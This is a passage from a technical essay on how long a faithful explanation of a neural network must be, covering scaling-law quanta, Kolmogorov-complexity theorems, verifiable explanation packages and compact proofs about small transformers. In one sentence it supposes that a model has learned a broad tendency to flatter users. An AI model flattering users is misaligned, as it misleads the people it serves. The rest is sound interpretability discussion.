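They also tried to count the quanta more directly. They took 10,000 words or parts of words that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose predictions depended on the weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank with an exponent of about −1.24 (a = 0.24), compared with the −1.083 (a = 0.083) that the loss curve implied.

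| Source of the exponent | a | Quanta needed to halve the unexplained part | Quanta needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the groups in Pythia | 0.24 | 18 times as many | 15,000 times as many |
| Round figure used above | 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |
| Loss of the Pythia models | 0.083 | 4,200 times as many | 1.1 trillion times as many |
| Loss in Kaplan's study | 0.076 | 9,100 times as many | 14 trillion times as many |

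Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the group measurement at 0.2 or more, and regard the two values as compatible. But if a is anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, halving the unexplained part could take between 5 times and 33 million times as many quanta. The group measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the tail is manageable or hopeless. The alarming figures come from the loss curves, and they apply to explanations only if the theory behind them is right.

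### Whether the theory holds

The theory works reasonably well on artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, each of which asked whether an odd number of three particular bits were on. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar result with 64 puzzles. The average loss fell 22.6 times as gradually as the loss on a typical puzzle. These experiments show that a smooth curve can be made up of many separate steps, but the researchers had built the steps into the data.

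The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most words fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions use several quanta, but they say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also assumed that the quanta are independent. Minniti and colleagues drop that assumption, because a network that has learned to square a number can more easily learn to compute its eighth power. In their version, what a model learns next depends on the ratio of how often a skill is useful to how hard it is to learn, given what the model can already do.

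Other theories explain the same curves. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model predicts a larger exponent for model size than for training steps, and suggests that published results fit a rival model with equal exponents better. Michaud and colleagues had compared data from earlier studies and found it too messy to settle the matter.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls as the amount of training text grows, without assuming any list of skills. They use two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. They report a close match for models trained on two datasets, and say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of these scaling laws for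 any modern language model trained on natural language. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses separate skills for some kinds of data and a smooth function for others. A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence that a model consists of separate pieces that could be counted.

The long tail of facts doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a model's accuracy in recalling scholarly references depends on its size and on how often the topic appears in its training data. Larger models improve mostly on rarer topics. Games also have many rare cases. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the frequencies of positions follow a power law when AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, plays Connect Four or Pentago. But a game can have a long tail of positions without a long tail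 of rules, as the game with the counters shows.

### Long explanations that people can use

A very long explanation can still be useful if people can find the part they need and understand it without most of the rest. Someone can look up balloons in an encyclopaedia and understand the article without reading the one about Bolivia. Similarly, programmers maintain operating systems that are too long for any of them to know in full. Isolated facts suit this approach, since the founding year of one university has little to do with that of another.

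Michaud and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from their theory. If it is correct, they write, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta", and people could perhaps translate the quanta into something like computer code. Minniti and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most large language models, to turn numerals into English, so that 42 becomes "forty-two". They identified candidate quanta from changes in the network during training, then used them to build a more readable model that kept much of the original's behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the task was easy, because about thirty words are enough to name every number below a million.

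Looking things up also helps only people who know what to look for. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned about balloons needs one entry, but someone who shares Olah's aim of ruling out a behaviour in every situation may have to check them all.

### A few mechanisms may do most of the work

An explanation only has to match the model, which has learned a finite number of quanta, rather than the perfect predictor assumed in the reading times above. Suppose the model has learned a billion quanta, and a is 0.1. About 310 of them then account for half of the total improvement and take 25 minutes to read. About 5 million account for 90 percent and take three and a half years. Reaching 99 percent requires about 500 million quanta and 340 years of reading.

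So one determined person could read an explanation of most of what this imaginary model does, measured by how much each quantum improves its predictions. A broad tendency, such as flattering the user, would probably appear early in the list because it affects many conversations. But a quantum can be important and still hardly affect the average. Hendrycks and Hiscott's rare cases would mostly be in the last 10 percent.

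### What happens when models shrink

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that a very short explanation would imply that the model was much larger than necessary. Some evidence suggests that many models are much larger than they need to be. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention, in support of a different approach to interpretability, that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers.

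Newer models also do more with fewer weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) discusses the "Densing Law", a claim by Huang and colleagues that models' capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months. In Li's example, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That is a tenfold reduction, whereas the law would imply more than a thousandfold over three years. Even so, the example shows that the older model's size was a poor guide to how many weights the exam requires. The two models may still behave differently on other tasks.

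Li then tested whether factual knowledge can also fit into smaller models over time, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions cover facts such as when an institution was founded, or a little-known computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Across 100 models with public weights and known release dates, newer models answered hardly any more questions correctly than older ones of the same size. The share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and below the 1.29 predicted by the Densing Law. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

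Li's explanation is that a fact of this kind has a minimum length. If a university could have been founded in any year between 1500 and 2025, recording the right one takes about nine bits, and better reasoning can't replace them. Studies that Li cites estimate that models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could hold 250 to 450 gigabytes of facts. Reading 250 gigabytes would take almost 1,400 years, or about eight times as long if the facts were written in ordinary English.

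The study has some weaknesses. Li, who works at Pine AI, dropped questions that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong. This makes the link between knowledge and size look tighter than it otherwise would, though it doesn't obviously explain why newer models didn't improve. Li also chose facts that nobody could work out from other facts. The results are good evidence that such facts don't compress, but they don't show how much of a model these facts take up.

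These findings support Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, but they also help the defenders of long explanations. The knowledge that does not shrink is the easiest for people to look up one item at a time. People most need explanations of how skills such as reasoning and following instructions work, and those skills have shrunk.

Making a model smaller doesn't explain how it works. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 weights. At 250 numbers a minute, someone could read them all in less than seven hours and still have no idea how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording add that even networks for recognising handwritten digits don't readily compress into a form that people can read.

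Methods for shrinking networks are designed to preserve the outputs, not to make the weights easier to understand. A zip file, similarly, is shorter than the document it contains but harder to read. Shrinking a network may make it harder to interpret, because fewer neurons are left to represent the same features, which increases superposition.

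## What has been proved about the length of faithful explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could explain a large model, but they don't prove that it couldn't. Some theorists have looked for a proof by treating an explanation as a computer program and asking how short that program can be.

Their results are easiest to test on a model that stores only unrelated facts. Suppose it answers a million numbered questions, and each right answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, chosen by 20 coin tosses. The answers take up 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Hardly any table like this has a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one in a thousand possible tables can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. Yet "it looks facts up in a table" is a true seven-word description of the model.

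### At least one error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates it. K(f) and K(g) are their Kolmogorov complexities, the lengths of the shortest programs that compute them. Rao proves that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c depends only on the programming language, then g gives a different output from f for at least one input. The proof is very short. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f couldn't be longer than it.

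The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program equivalent to the model, which may be much smaller than the file of weights. For example, a few lines of trigonometry can replace all the weights of the clock network, so its exact explanation can be short. The theorem also guarantees only that an explanation shorter than that program will be wrong on at least one input. An explanation of a language model that failed on just one of the 10^47 possible ten-word prompts would be consistent with the theorem, and most people would gladly accept it.

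A more useful question is how quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer. Rao defines a function that gives the smallest error possible with an explanation of at most k bits, and tries to calculate it for two kinds of model. One is a random table of yes/no answers. According to Rao, an explanation even slightly shorter than the table almost always gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. This is too strong, since storing 60 percent of the answers and guessing the rest would give only about 20 percent errors. Rao's calculation does support the claim for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length. Any particular explanation is extremely unlikely to match three quarters of a random table, and there are too few explanations that short for one to succeed by luck.

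The other kind of model is a smooth function, whose output can change only so fast as its inputs change. Rao divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. If L is the maximum steepness, δ the acceptable error and d the number of inputs, the length of this explanation is at most on the order of

(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)

A grid with ten cells along each side has 100 values to record for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. The formula shows that an explanation of this length is enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one, so it doesn't establish Rao's conclusion that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao's second theorem is meant to rule out shorter explanations, but it fails for a function that always gives the same output, which is perfectly smooth and takes one number to describe. Even where the second theorem holds, the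 length it requires grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

A counting argument shows that the conclusion still holds for some smooth functions. Suppose a flat surface has a small bump in every cell of the grid, each pointing up or down. If the acceptable error is less than the height of a bump, no explanation can fit two of these surfaces. With 10 billion cells, almost all of the surfaces therefore need explanations of about 10 billion bits.

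A trained model with many inputs can't be one of these surfaces, because its weights describe it exactly in fewer bits than such a surface needs. A trillion one-byte weights contain 8 trillion bits, while a typical bumpy surface with 13 inputs and ten cells along each side needs about 10 trillion. Language models work with thousands of numbers at each step, so the exponential formula doesn't apply to them. Their explanations never have to be longer than the weights and the code that runs them.

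### Explanations and performance

A model that does its job badly can be very easy to explain. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore include the model's performance in their theorem. They call the result a quadrilemma, because it concerns four conditions that cannot all hold:

- the model works in a complicated environment
- it performs well
- its explanation is completely faithful
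- people can understand the explanation

In a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang gave examples of how easy the problem becomes if any one of these is missing. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a complete one-line explanation, but it's useless. A chatbot whose task is to repeat whatever the user types can do it perfectly and still have a one-line explanation. And a good chatbot's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody can read them.

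Suzuki and Wang argue that an explanation has to be short for people to understand it, so proving that no short one exists is enough, without a mathematical definition of understanding. They say their theorem would also rule out very long explanations that are easy to understand because they are repetitive, since these have short equivalents. For example, a one-line program can print "01" a million times.

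The other three conditions have exact definitions. The model gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) when the input is x. Its performance is the log-perplexity, −log Q(y|x), which is the surprise from the two-part code, measured on the correct output. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes. The complexity of the environment is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output when given the input. Averaged over inputs and correct outputs, the theorem is

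surprise + length of explanation + small terms ≥ complexity of the correct output

with everything in bits. The small terms are a constant that doesn't depend on the model and another that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length. For an explanation of 20 million bits, the logarithmic term is about 49 bits.

The proof uses a two-part message. Suppose Bob has a question and Alice wants to send him the correct answer. She can send an explanation of the model, from which he can calculate the probability the model gives each possible answer, and then a code that picks out the correct one. The code's length is about the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

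The million-question model shows how the two main terms trade off. Below, the model either assigns probability 1 to the correct answer or treats all 1,048,576 possible answers as equally likely, which adds 20 bits of surprise for that question.

| What the model knows | Total surprise | Shortest exact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 0 | About 20 million bits |
| The first half of the answers | 10 million bits | About 10 million bits |
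| Nothing | 20 million bits | One sentence |

The total is the same in every row, apart from the small terms. An explanation can be shorter only if the model knows less.

Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem also applies to explanations that cover a model's activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers can count the activations as part of the output, and the same inequality applies.

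### How much the theorem requires

The figures in the table treat a million answers as one long output. For a single answer, the theorem requires very little. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. A 500-word answer is about 24,000 bits of plain text, so the theorem never requires much more than a page to explain the model's behaviour on that question. Averaging over many questions doesn't change this. For one of the 20-bit answers in the table, the constant probably cancels the requirement completely, because it includes the lengths of the interpreter and the decoder.

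Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole model, which must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation of any one response. But the resulting minimum is still only the length of the longest answer. To get a large minimum, the theorem has to be applied to a long list of questions at once. This is valid because a short program can apply an explanation of the whole model to each question in turn. In the example, 1,000 questions require an explanation of about 2.5 kilobytes, and a million require 2.5 megabytes. A billion questions would still require only 2.5 megabytes, because the extra ones would be repeats.

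The minimum length set by the theorem therefore depends on how much incompressible material the correct answers contain, regardless of how many weights the model has. A person can sometimes read an explanation of that length. Written out in digits, the table is about 7 megabytes, and the full-time reader from the earlier sections could finish it in about ten working days. Memorising it would be much harder, because the table has about 6 million digits and the world record for memorising digits of pi, which Suzuki and Wang cite, is 70,000.

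Nobody can compute this minimum length for a language model. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is large, because programs couldn't write good text before large language models. Like Hinton's remark about pedestrians, this assumes that people would have found a short program if one existed. Li's study of obscure facts is better evidence. If a model contains 250 gigabytes of facts that can't be compressed, and outputs them with high confidence, a complete explanation for a reader who knows none of them can't be much shorter than 250 gigabytes.

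A reader who already knows the facts needs a much shorter explanation. If the reader has the table of a million answers, "It gives the correct answer to every question" is a complete and exact explanation of a model that makes no errors. If the model gets 10,000 answers wrong, the reader also needs a list of the errors, with 20 bits for each question's number and 20 for the wrong answer. The list takes 50 kilobytes instead of 2.5 megabytes. This is consistent with the theorem, because the table is then part of the interpreter, whose length is included in the constant. Similarly, someone with a good encyclopaedia needs less explanation of a language model's general knowledge, and probably most wants to know about the model's errors.

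The theorem is also weak when there are many acceptable answers. Suppose a model must predict a million fresh coin tosses. The results almost certainly have no short description, so their complexity is about a million bits. But the best possible model gives heads and tails equal probability, so its surprise is also a million bits. One sentence explains that model completely. More generally, a lemma in the paper implies that the required length never exceeds the complexity of the answers' true probabilities. A language model that writes poems has to spread its probability over a vast number of poems, and all the resulting surprise counts towards the total.

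Suzuki and Wang use complexity instead of entropy, which is the average surprise of a perfect predictor. No model can have lower average surprise than the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would hold however short the explanation was. The two measures differ when an answer looks random but is fixed. Their example is an environment where the only correct output is one particular long, patternless string. A perfect predictor has zero surprise there, so the entropy is zero, but any exact explanation of it has to contain the string.

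Measuring the complexity of the true probabilities directly doesn't work. An environment can hide a long secret in a tiny difference between the probabilities of two outputs. A complete description of the environment would reveal the secret, so it has to be long. But a very simple model that ignores the difference performs almost perfectly.

Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that their theorem ignores running time. The minimum length it sets for an explanation of a perfect Go player is therefore at most about a page, because a program that plays perfectly by search fits on a page, even though it would never finish running. Lillicrap and Kording may still be right about the rules for judging a position, but this theorem doesn't support their claim.

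### Counting every part

An explanation's length also depends on what counts as part of it. A researcher could claim to explain the million-question model with the rule "give the number stored in the row for that question". The rule is short, but nobody can apply it without the rows.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* deals with explanations that have to stand alone. They must take inputs and produce outputs, and people must be able to check them without the original model. Such an explanation includes everything needed to apply and check it:

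- decoders and adapters, which translate between the explanation's terms and the actual inputs and outputs
- selectors, which determine where each rule applies
- corrections for whatever the rules get wrong
- a certificate for checking the result

The paper defines the behaviour as a finite list of the model's inputs and outputs, and proves that anyone can compile an exact package of this kind into a simulator that reproduces the list by running the package's parts in order. Since the simulator is a program that reproduces the list, the package can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. The logic resembles Rao's, but the paper emphasises contributions to length that people tend to leave out.

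Most of a local explanation's length can be hidden in its selector, the part that specifies which inputs it covers. In the million-question table, about half of the answers are odd numbers. For those questions, "the answer is odd" is an exact rule of only four words. But a reader can't use it without knowing which questions it covers, and because the answers are random, specifying them takes about a million bits, one for each question. This is the same information as the last bit of every answer, so the rule saves nothing. A local explanation of the first thousand questions doesn't have this problem, because "the first thousand" is easy to specify. It needs 20,000 bits for the answers and hardly anything else.

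Corrections to an approximate explanation can also be short if its errors follow a simple pattern. One sentence can describe the errors if the explanation fails only on questions about events before 1900, but if it fails on 10,000 questions with no common pattern, the reader needs a list.

Explanations based on sparse autoencoders also have hidden parts. Suppose a researcher explains one response with ten features from a layer of 10,000 neurons. Each feature is a direction given by 10,000 numbers, so the ten features stand for 100,000 numbers that the explanation doesn't show. The reconstruction error adds another 10,000 for every word of the text. The ten labels could still be very helpful, but they can't replace that part of the model. According to its abstract, *Verifiable Explanations* found large gaps between the visible explanation and the full package in experiments on a variety of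 models. It recommends that researchers "report the whole ledger, not just the visible artifact".

This is good advice for comparing methods, since a method can appear to give shorter explanations just by moving details into a larger dictionary. But the theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the explanation stand alone, and researchers studying a model can normally consult the model itself for details. The theorem's limit applies to explanations that replace the model, so an explanation used alongside the model can be much shorter and still be useful.

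### When a short explanation is informative

Many popular methods give short explanations of single outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much someone can learn about a model from them. They start with all the functions the model could plausibly be, and call an explanation informative if it narrows down how those functions behave. They prove that several common kinds of explanation are uninformative if the range of plausible functions is too wide.

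One kind of explanation is a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each input. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant with an income of £30,000 a score of 0.60, and the gradient is 0.01 per £1,000. If the model could be any differentiable function, meaning any function with a definite slope everywhere, the gradient does not limit the score at any other income. The score could be zero at £30,001. The gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows that the slope changes slowly. If it can change by at most 0.001 for every extra £1,000 of income, the score at £35,000 must be between about 0.64 and 0.66, close to the 0.65 that a constant slope would give.

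Günther and colleagues find the same problem with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Knowing that the bank would have accepted the applicant with £32,000 doesn't settle what it would have done with £33,000. They also prove that two other methods are uninformative for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and anchors looks for a few parts that are enough to keep the output the same in most cases. Both methods become informative if the tree's depth is limited. A very deep tree can treat every input separately, but a tree that uses at most three yes/no questions per input can sort inputs into only eight groups.

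The million-question model is like the very deep tree, because the answer to question 5 has no bearing on the answer to question 6. If the answers lay on a straight line, a reader could work out all of them from any two. So a reader can learn much more from a short explanation of one output if they already know something about the whole model, such as how sharply its slope can change. Establishing that can be the hard part, and a complete count of the explanation's length would include the evidence for it.

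These results apply to explanations of a model's outputs. They don't show that the weights and activations are equally uninformative, and studying them may be a good way to narrow down the plausible functions.

### What the theorems leave open

The first three results are convincing, but they apply only to exact accounts. Nobody will write an exact, stand-alone account of the million-question model in much less than 2.5 megabytes. Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete, which is sensible if the facts in a model are as incompressible as they seem. Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand and negligible error. The theorem that every simpler explanation has at least one error doesn't prove this, because one error in 10^47 prompts is negligible by most standards.

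Approximate explanations can be shorter, but not much shorter when the data are random. If the answers in the table are measurements and an error of 0.1 percent of the full range is acceptable, the first ten bits of each answer are enough, which cuts the explanation to 1.25 megabytes. Suzuki and Wang's theorem still applies if we treat this approximate explanation as a small model that makes its own predictions. The approximate explanation saves 10 million bits of length but adds 10 million bits of surprise, because it can't predict the last ten bits of each answer.

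The saving in length can be much larger if the behaviour has more structure. A certificate is a set of input features that determines a model's output whatever the other features are. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* notes that certificates are generally much shorter if they are allowed a small error rate. Suppose the bank accepts anyone who earns enough and passes at least 10 of 100 minor checks, and each applicant has an even chance of passing each check. An exact certificate for an accepted applicant has to include the income and ten of the checks. But almost everyone passes at least ten, so the income alone predicts acceptance with a tiny chance of error. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that exact explanations of this kind can be too large for people to understand. It describes probabilistic versions that guarantee an error rate below a chosen threshold,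 with practical algorithms for several families of classifiers.

Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work. Their theorem doesn't determine how long an explanation of a language model must be if it only has to match the model on 99 percent of ordinary prompts.

An account of one behaviour can also be short, even if it covers an unlimited number of inputs. When a text repeats a phrase, as in the Harry Potter example, the right continuation is already in the prompt. A very short program can find and copy it, so C(y|x) is close to zero and the theorem sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. A small circuit that explains this behaviour is consistent with the theorem, even in a model that also contains 250 gigabytes of facts. The table has no behaviours like this, because no rule covers more than one of its answers.

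Finally, the theorems don't cover descriptions of the kind of mechanism a model uses, such as "It looks facts up in a table." This sentence isn't an explanation under Rao's definition because it doesn't give an output for each input. It isn't completely faithful under Suzuki and Wang's definition because no interpreter could use it to calculate the answer to question 5. By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, someone who knew only this sentence wouldn't understand the model.

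However, the sentence does help predict how the model behaves. If it is true, changing one entry in the table will change one answer and none of the other 999,999. Studying the first half of the answers won't help predict the second half, and the model will have no stored answer to question 1,000,001. Researchers can test the first of these predictions on a sample of entries, and a model that calculated its answers from a formula would probably fail the test. Suppose each entry is a fact about a different person, and one of them asks the company running the model to delete theirs. Once someone has checked the seven-word sentence, the company can use it to tell whether the deletion will affect anyone else's entry, without reading the 2.5 megabytes.

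## The case for measuring an explanation by what it establishes

The seven-word sentence about the table is useful because it settles a particular question about the model. Some researchers think all explanations should be judged this way. They start with a claim about the model, such as "it gives the right answer at least 95 percent of the time", and compare how much work it takes to establish the claim with and without the explanation. By this standard, an explanation can be as long as the model and still be good.

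### Short files that explain nothing

Being short is not enough to make an explanation of a model good. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a post on an online forum, discusses the example of a ZIP archive of a model's weights. ZIP probably shrinks weights more than any interpretability technique does, but zipping a network doesn't make anyone feel that they understand it.

The post suggests that understanding also requires access, meaning that someone who understands a system can answer a question about one part without going through the rest. A ZIP file lacks this property, since a program usually has to unpack much of it to recover something from the middle. Locally decodable codes allow this kind of access by letting a reader recover any bit of the original message from a few bits of the encoded one, even if some of the encoded message is corrupted. However, if the reader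 may look at only two bits, the encoded message has to be exponentially longer than the original. The post speculates that understanding involves a similar trade-off between shortness and access.

This comparison is rather weak, because the extra length is needed to survive corruption. Anyone can look up one entry in an undamaged table without making the table any longer. Programmers can also easily modify ZIP's method to give quick access to each part, as one reply points out, but the result would still explain nothing.

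Other replies are about what ZIP is compressing in the weights. One guess is that most of the saving comes from the way computers store numbers, because the usual format has room for enormous values while most weights are close to zero. If so, random numbers with the same spread would shrink about as much as trained weights.

Another reply gives the example of a small grid of weights containing 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. ZIP can compress the repeated digits, but someone who recognises the numbers can replace them with "rotate by 54 degrees" (the reply mistakenly gives 36). That description is shorter, and it also lets the reader work out that twenty such rotations return every point to where it started, which is hard to see from the numbers and harder to see from the ZIP file.

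*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) similarly contrasts Johannes Kepler with an imaginary stenographer. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. The stenographer could make Brahe's records much shorter by copying them in shorthand, but would learn nothing new about the planets. With Kepler's laws, an astronomer can work out where Mars was on a night when Brahe didn't look.

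Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Someone with such a model can predict facts instead of storing them, so understanding leads to compression but isn't the same thing. They think human understanding is especially compact because people have to show others that they understand something and teach it to them. An AI system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, and they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which is accurate but illegible.

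### The blueprint and the engine

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy isn't a central issue for the field. He compares a model to a Toyota Corolla. He wants a basic understanding of combustion engines rather than a description of every plate and cable in the car.

A critic who had worked on the proofs described below replied that this was the wrong length to worry about. The blueprint of the car corresponds to the list of weights. The critic argued that an explanation should shorten the record of every calculation the model makes on all of its training text. If a model has a trillion weights and trains on ten trillion words, with one multiplication and one addition per weight for each word, that record has about 2 × 10^25 steps. An explanation as long as the list of weights would still be 20 trillion times shorter.

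On this view, the record is an explanation, but a very long one. The critic imagines a 17th-century scholar with a frame-by-frame description of a moving Corolla. Once the scholar accepts that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands, each frame follows from the one before, and the only remaining difficulty is holding it all in mind. In a neural network, ordinary arithmetic takes the place of sparks and petrol, and people already understand arithmetic.

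The two positions are closer than they look. The principle of the combustion engine also greatly shortens the record, because one account of the cycle covers every turn of the engine. But the principle can be useful even if it proves nothing about a particular car. Someone who knows it can see why a car stops when it runs out of petrol, but can't tell from it whether a given Corolla's brakes work. A guarantee about one AI model likewise requires more than a general principle.

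### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights. They trained each model to pick the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and on average the models were right on 99.92 percent of sequences. They then tried to prove that each model's accuracy was at least some number b, with b as high as possible.

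Each proof consisted of a general theorem and a calculation. The theorem showed that the calculation, applied to any model of this kind, would give a number, b, that was never above the model's true accuracy. The calculation was much longer than the theorem, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations. They measured a proof's tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. The shortest possible proof requires no calculation and establishes only that the model is right at least 0 percent of the time. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and gets the exact accuracy.

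To find something in between, Gross and colleagues had to work out how the models pick the largest number. Each model has one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 45, the head gives the 50 almost 500 times as much weight as the 45. The order of the numbers has little effect on the weights. The head then copies whatever has the most weight to the output.

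The researchers turned different amounts of this account into 102 proof strategies. The figures below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the tricks | 2 million | 34.9% |

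The second proof uses the fact that the head takes an average. If none of the smaller numbers can make the model answer wrongly by itself, no mixture of them can either. To check 12, 50, 31, 45, it's enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 50, 12, 45 and 31, 50, 31, 45. There are at most about 262,000 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and the smaller one. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It counts a sequence as wrong whenever the model might fail on one of its simpler versions, even if the model gets the sequence itself right, so the guarantee falls, but by less than five percentage points.

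Even shorter proofs can't cover every set of three numbers, so they have to treat parts of the model separately and add up the worst cases. This can lose a lot of information. Suppose a household pays £100 a month for heating in winter and nothing in summer. Cooling costs up to £20 a month in winter and between £100 and £120 in summer. The household never pays less than £100 a month in total, but adding the lowest heating bill to the lowest cooling bill gives zero, because the two bills come from different seasons.

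Gross and colleagues avoid some of this waste by moving the average of one part into the other. In the example, average cooling costs are £10 in winter and £110 in summer, so heating plus average cooling comes to £110 in both seasons. Actual cooling costs are at most £10 below average, which gives the correct minimum of £100. In the proofs, this raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with almost no extra work. The method works because the researchers know which parts of the model barely vary.

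They also counted how many values someone would still have to look up after accepting each proof's account of the model's structure. The count is about a billion for brute force, one for each possible answer to each sequence. It is about 16,000 for the second proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. The models have only about 8,300 weights, so these accounts are hardly shorter than the blueprint, if at all. But they reduce the computation needed to check the accuracy claim by a factor of millions, which supports the critic's choice of what to measure.

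More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs assume that the weight the head gives a number doesn't depend on the last number in the sequence. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption better.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever method produced it. This could matter a great deal if machines start producing the explanations, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what found the explanation behind it. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, slides for a talk, Gross asks what people would need in order to trust an automated system for finding explanations, and proposes formal proof.

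### Errors that compound

The guarantees get worse as the proofs get shorter because the accounts leave out small details of the model. The head's weighting depends on several grids of numbers multiplied together. The product fits a simple rule very closely, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each grid before multiplying. The error in each grid was small, but they had no account of how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

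This problem gets worse with depth. If each of 20 steps could at worst triple an error, a proof has to allow for the error growing 3.5 billion times, even if in practice it fades. Explaining why the errors fade could improve the proof, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up.

The same difficulty appears in a follow-up on the clock network. Earlier studies identified which angles go into the network's middle layer and which come out, but they established what the layer does by running it on every input. This is brute force by the standard of compact proofs, and it leaves the layer unexplained.

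Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied this layer in a network that adds on a clock with 59 hours. They found that each of its 512 neurons contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles add up to roughly the area under a curve. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and φ goes once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

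With this account, Yip and colleagues could prove an upper limit on the layer's error for all 3,481 sums by going through the neurons once, without running any of the sums. The limit is 48 to 70 percent of the typical size of the area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3 to 5 percent. The limit is so loose because the proof assumes that the errors of all the rectangles add up. Too much area in one place partly cancels too little next to it, but they didn't know how to calculate this cancellation with little computation.

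Looking for a complete account also revealed something that earlier work had missed. The network's scores didn't quite fit the formula researchers had proposed for this type of network. That formula predicts very weak scores for some pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This signal raises the correct answer's score for just those pairs.

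### Estimates instead of proofs

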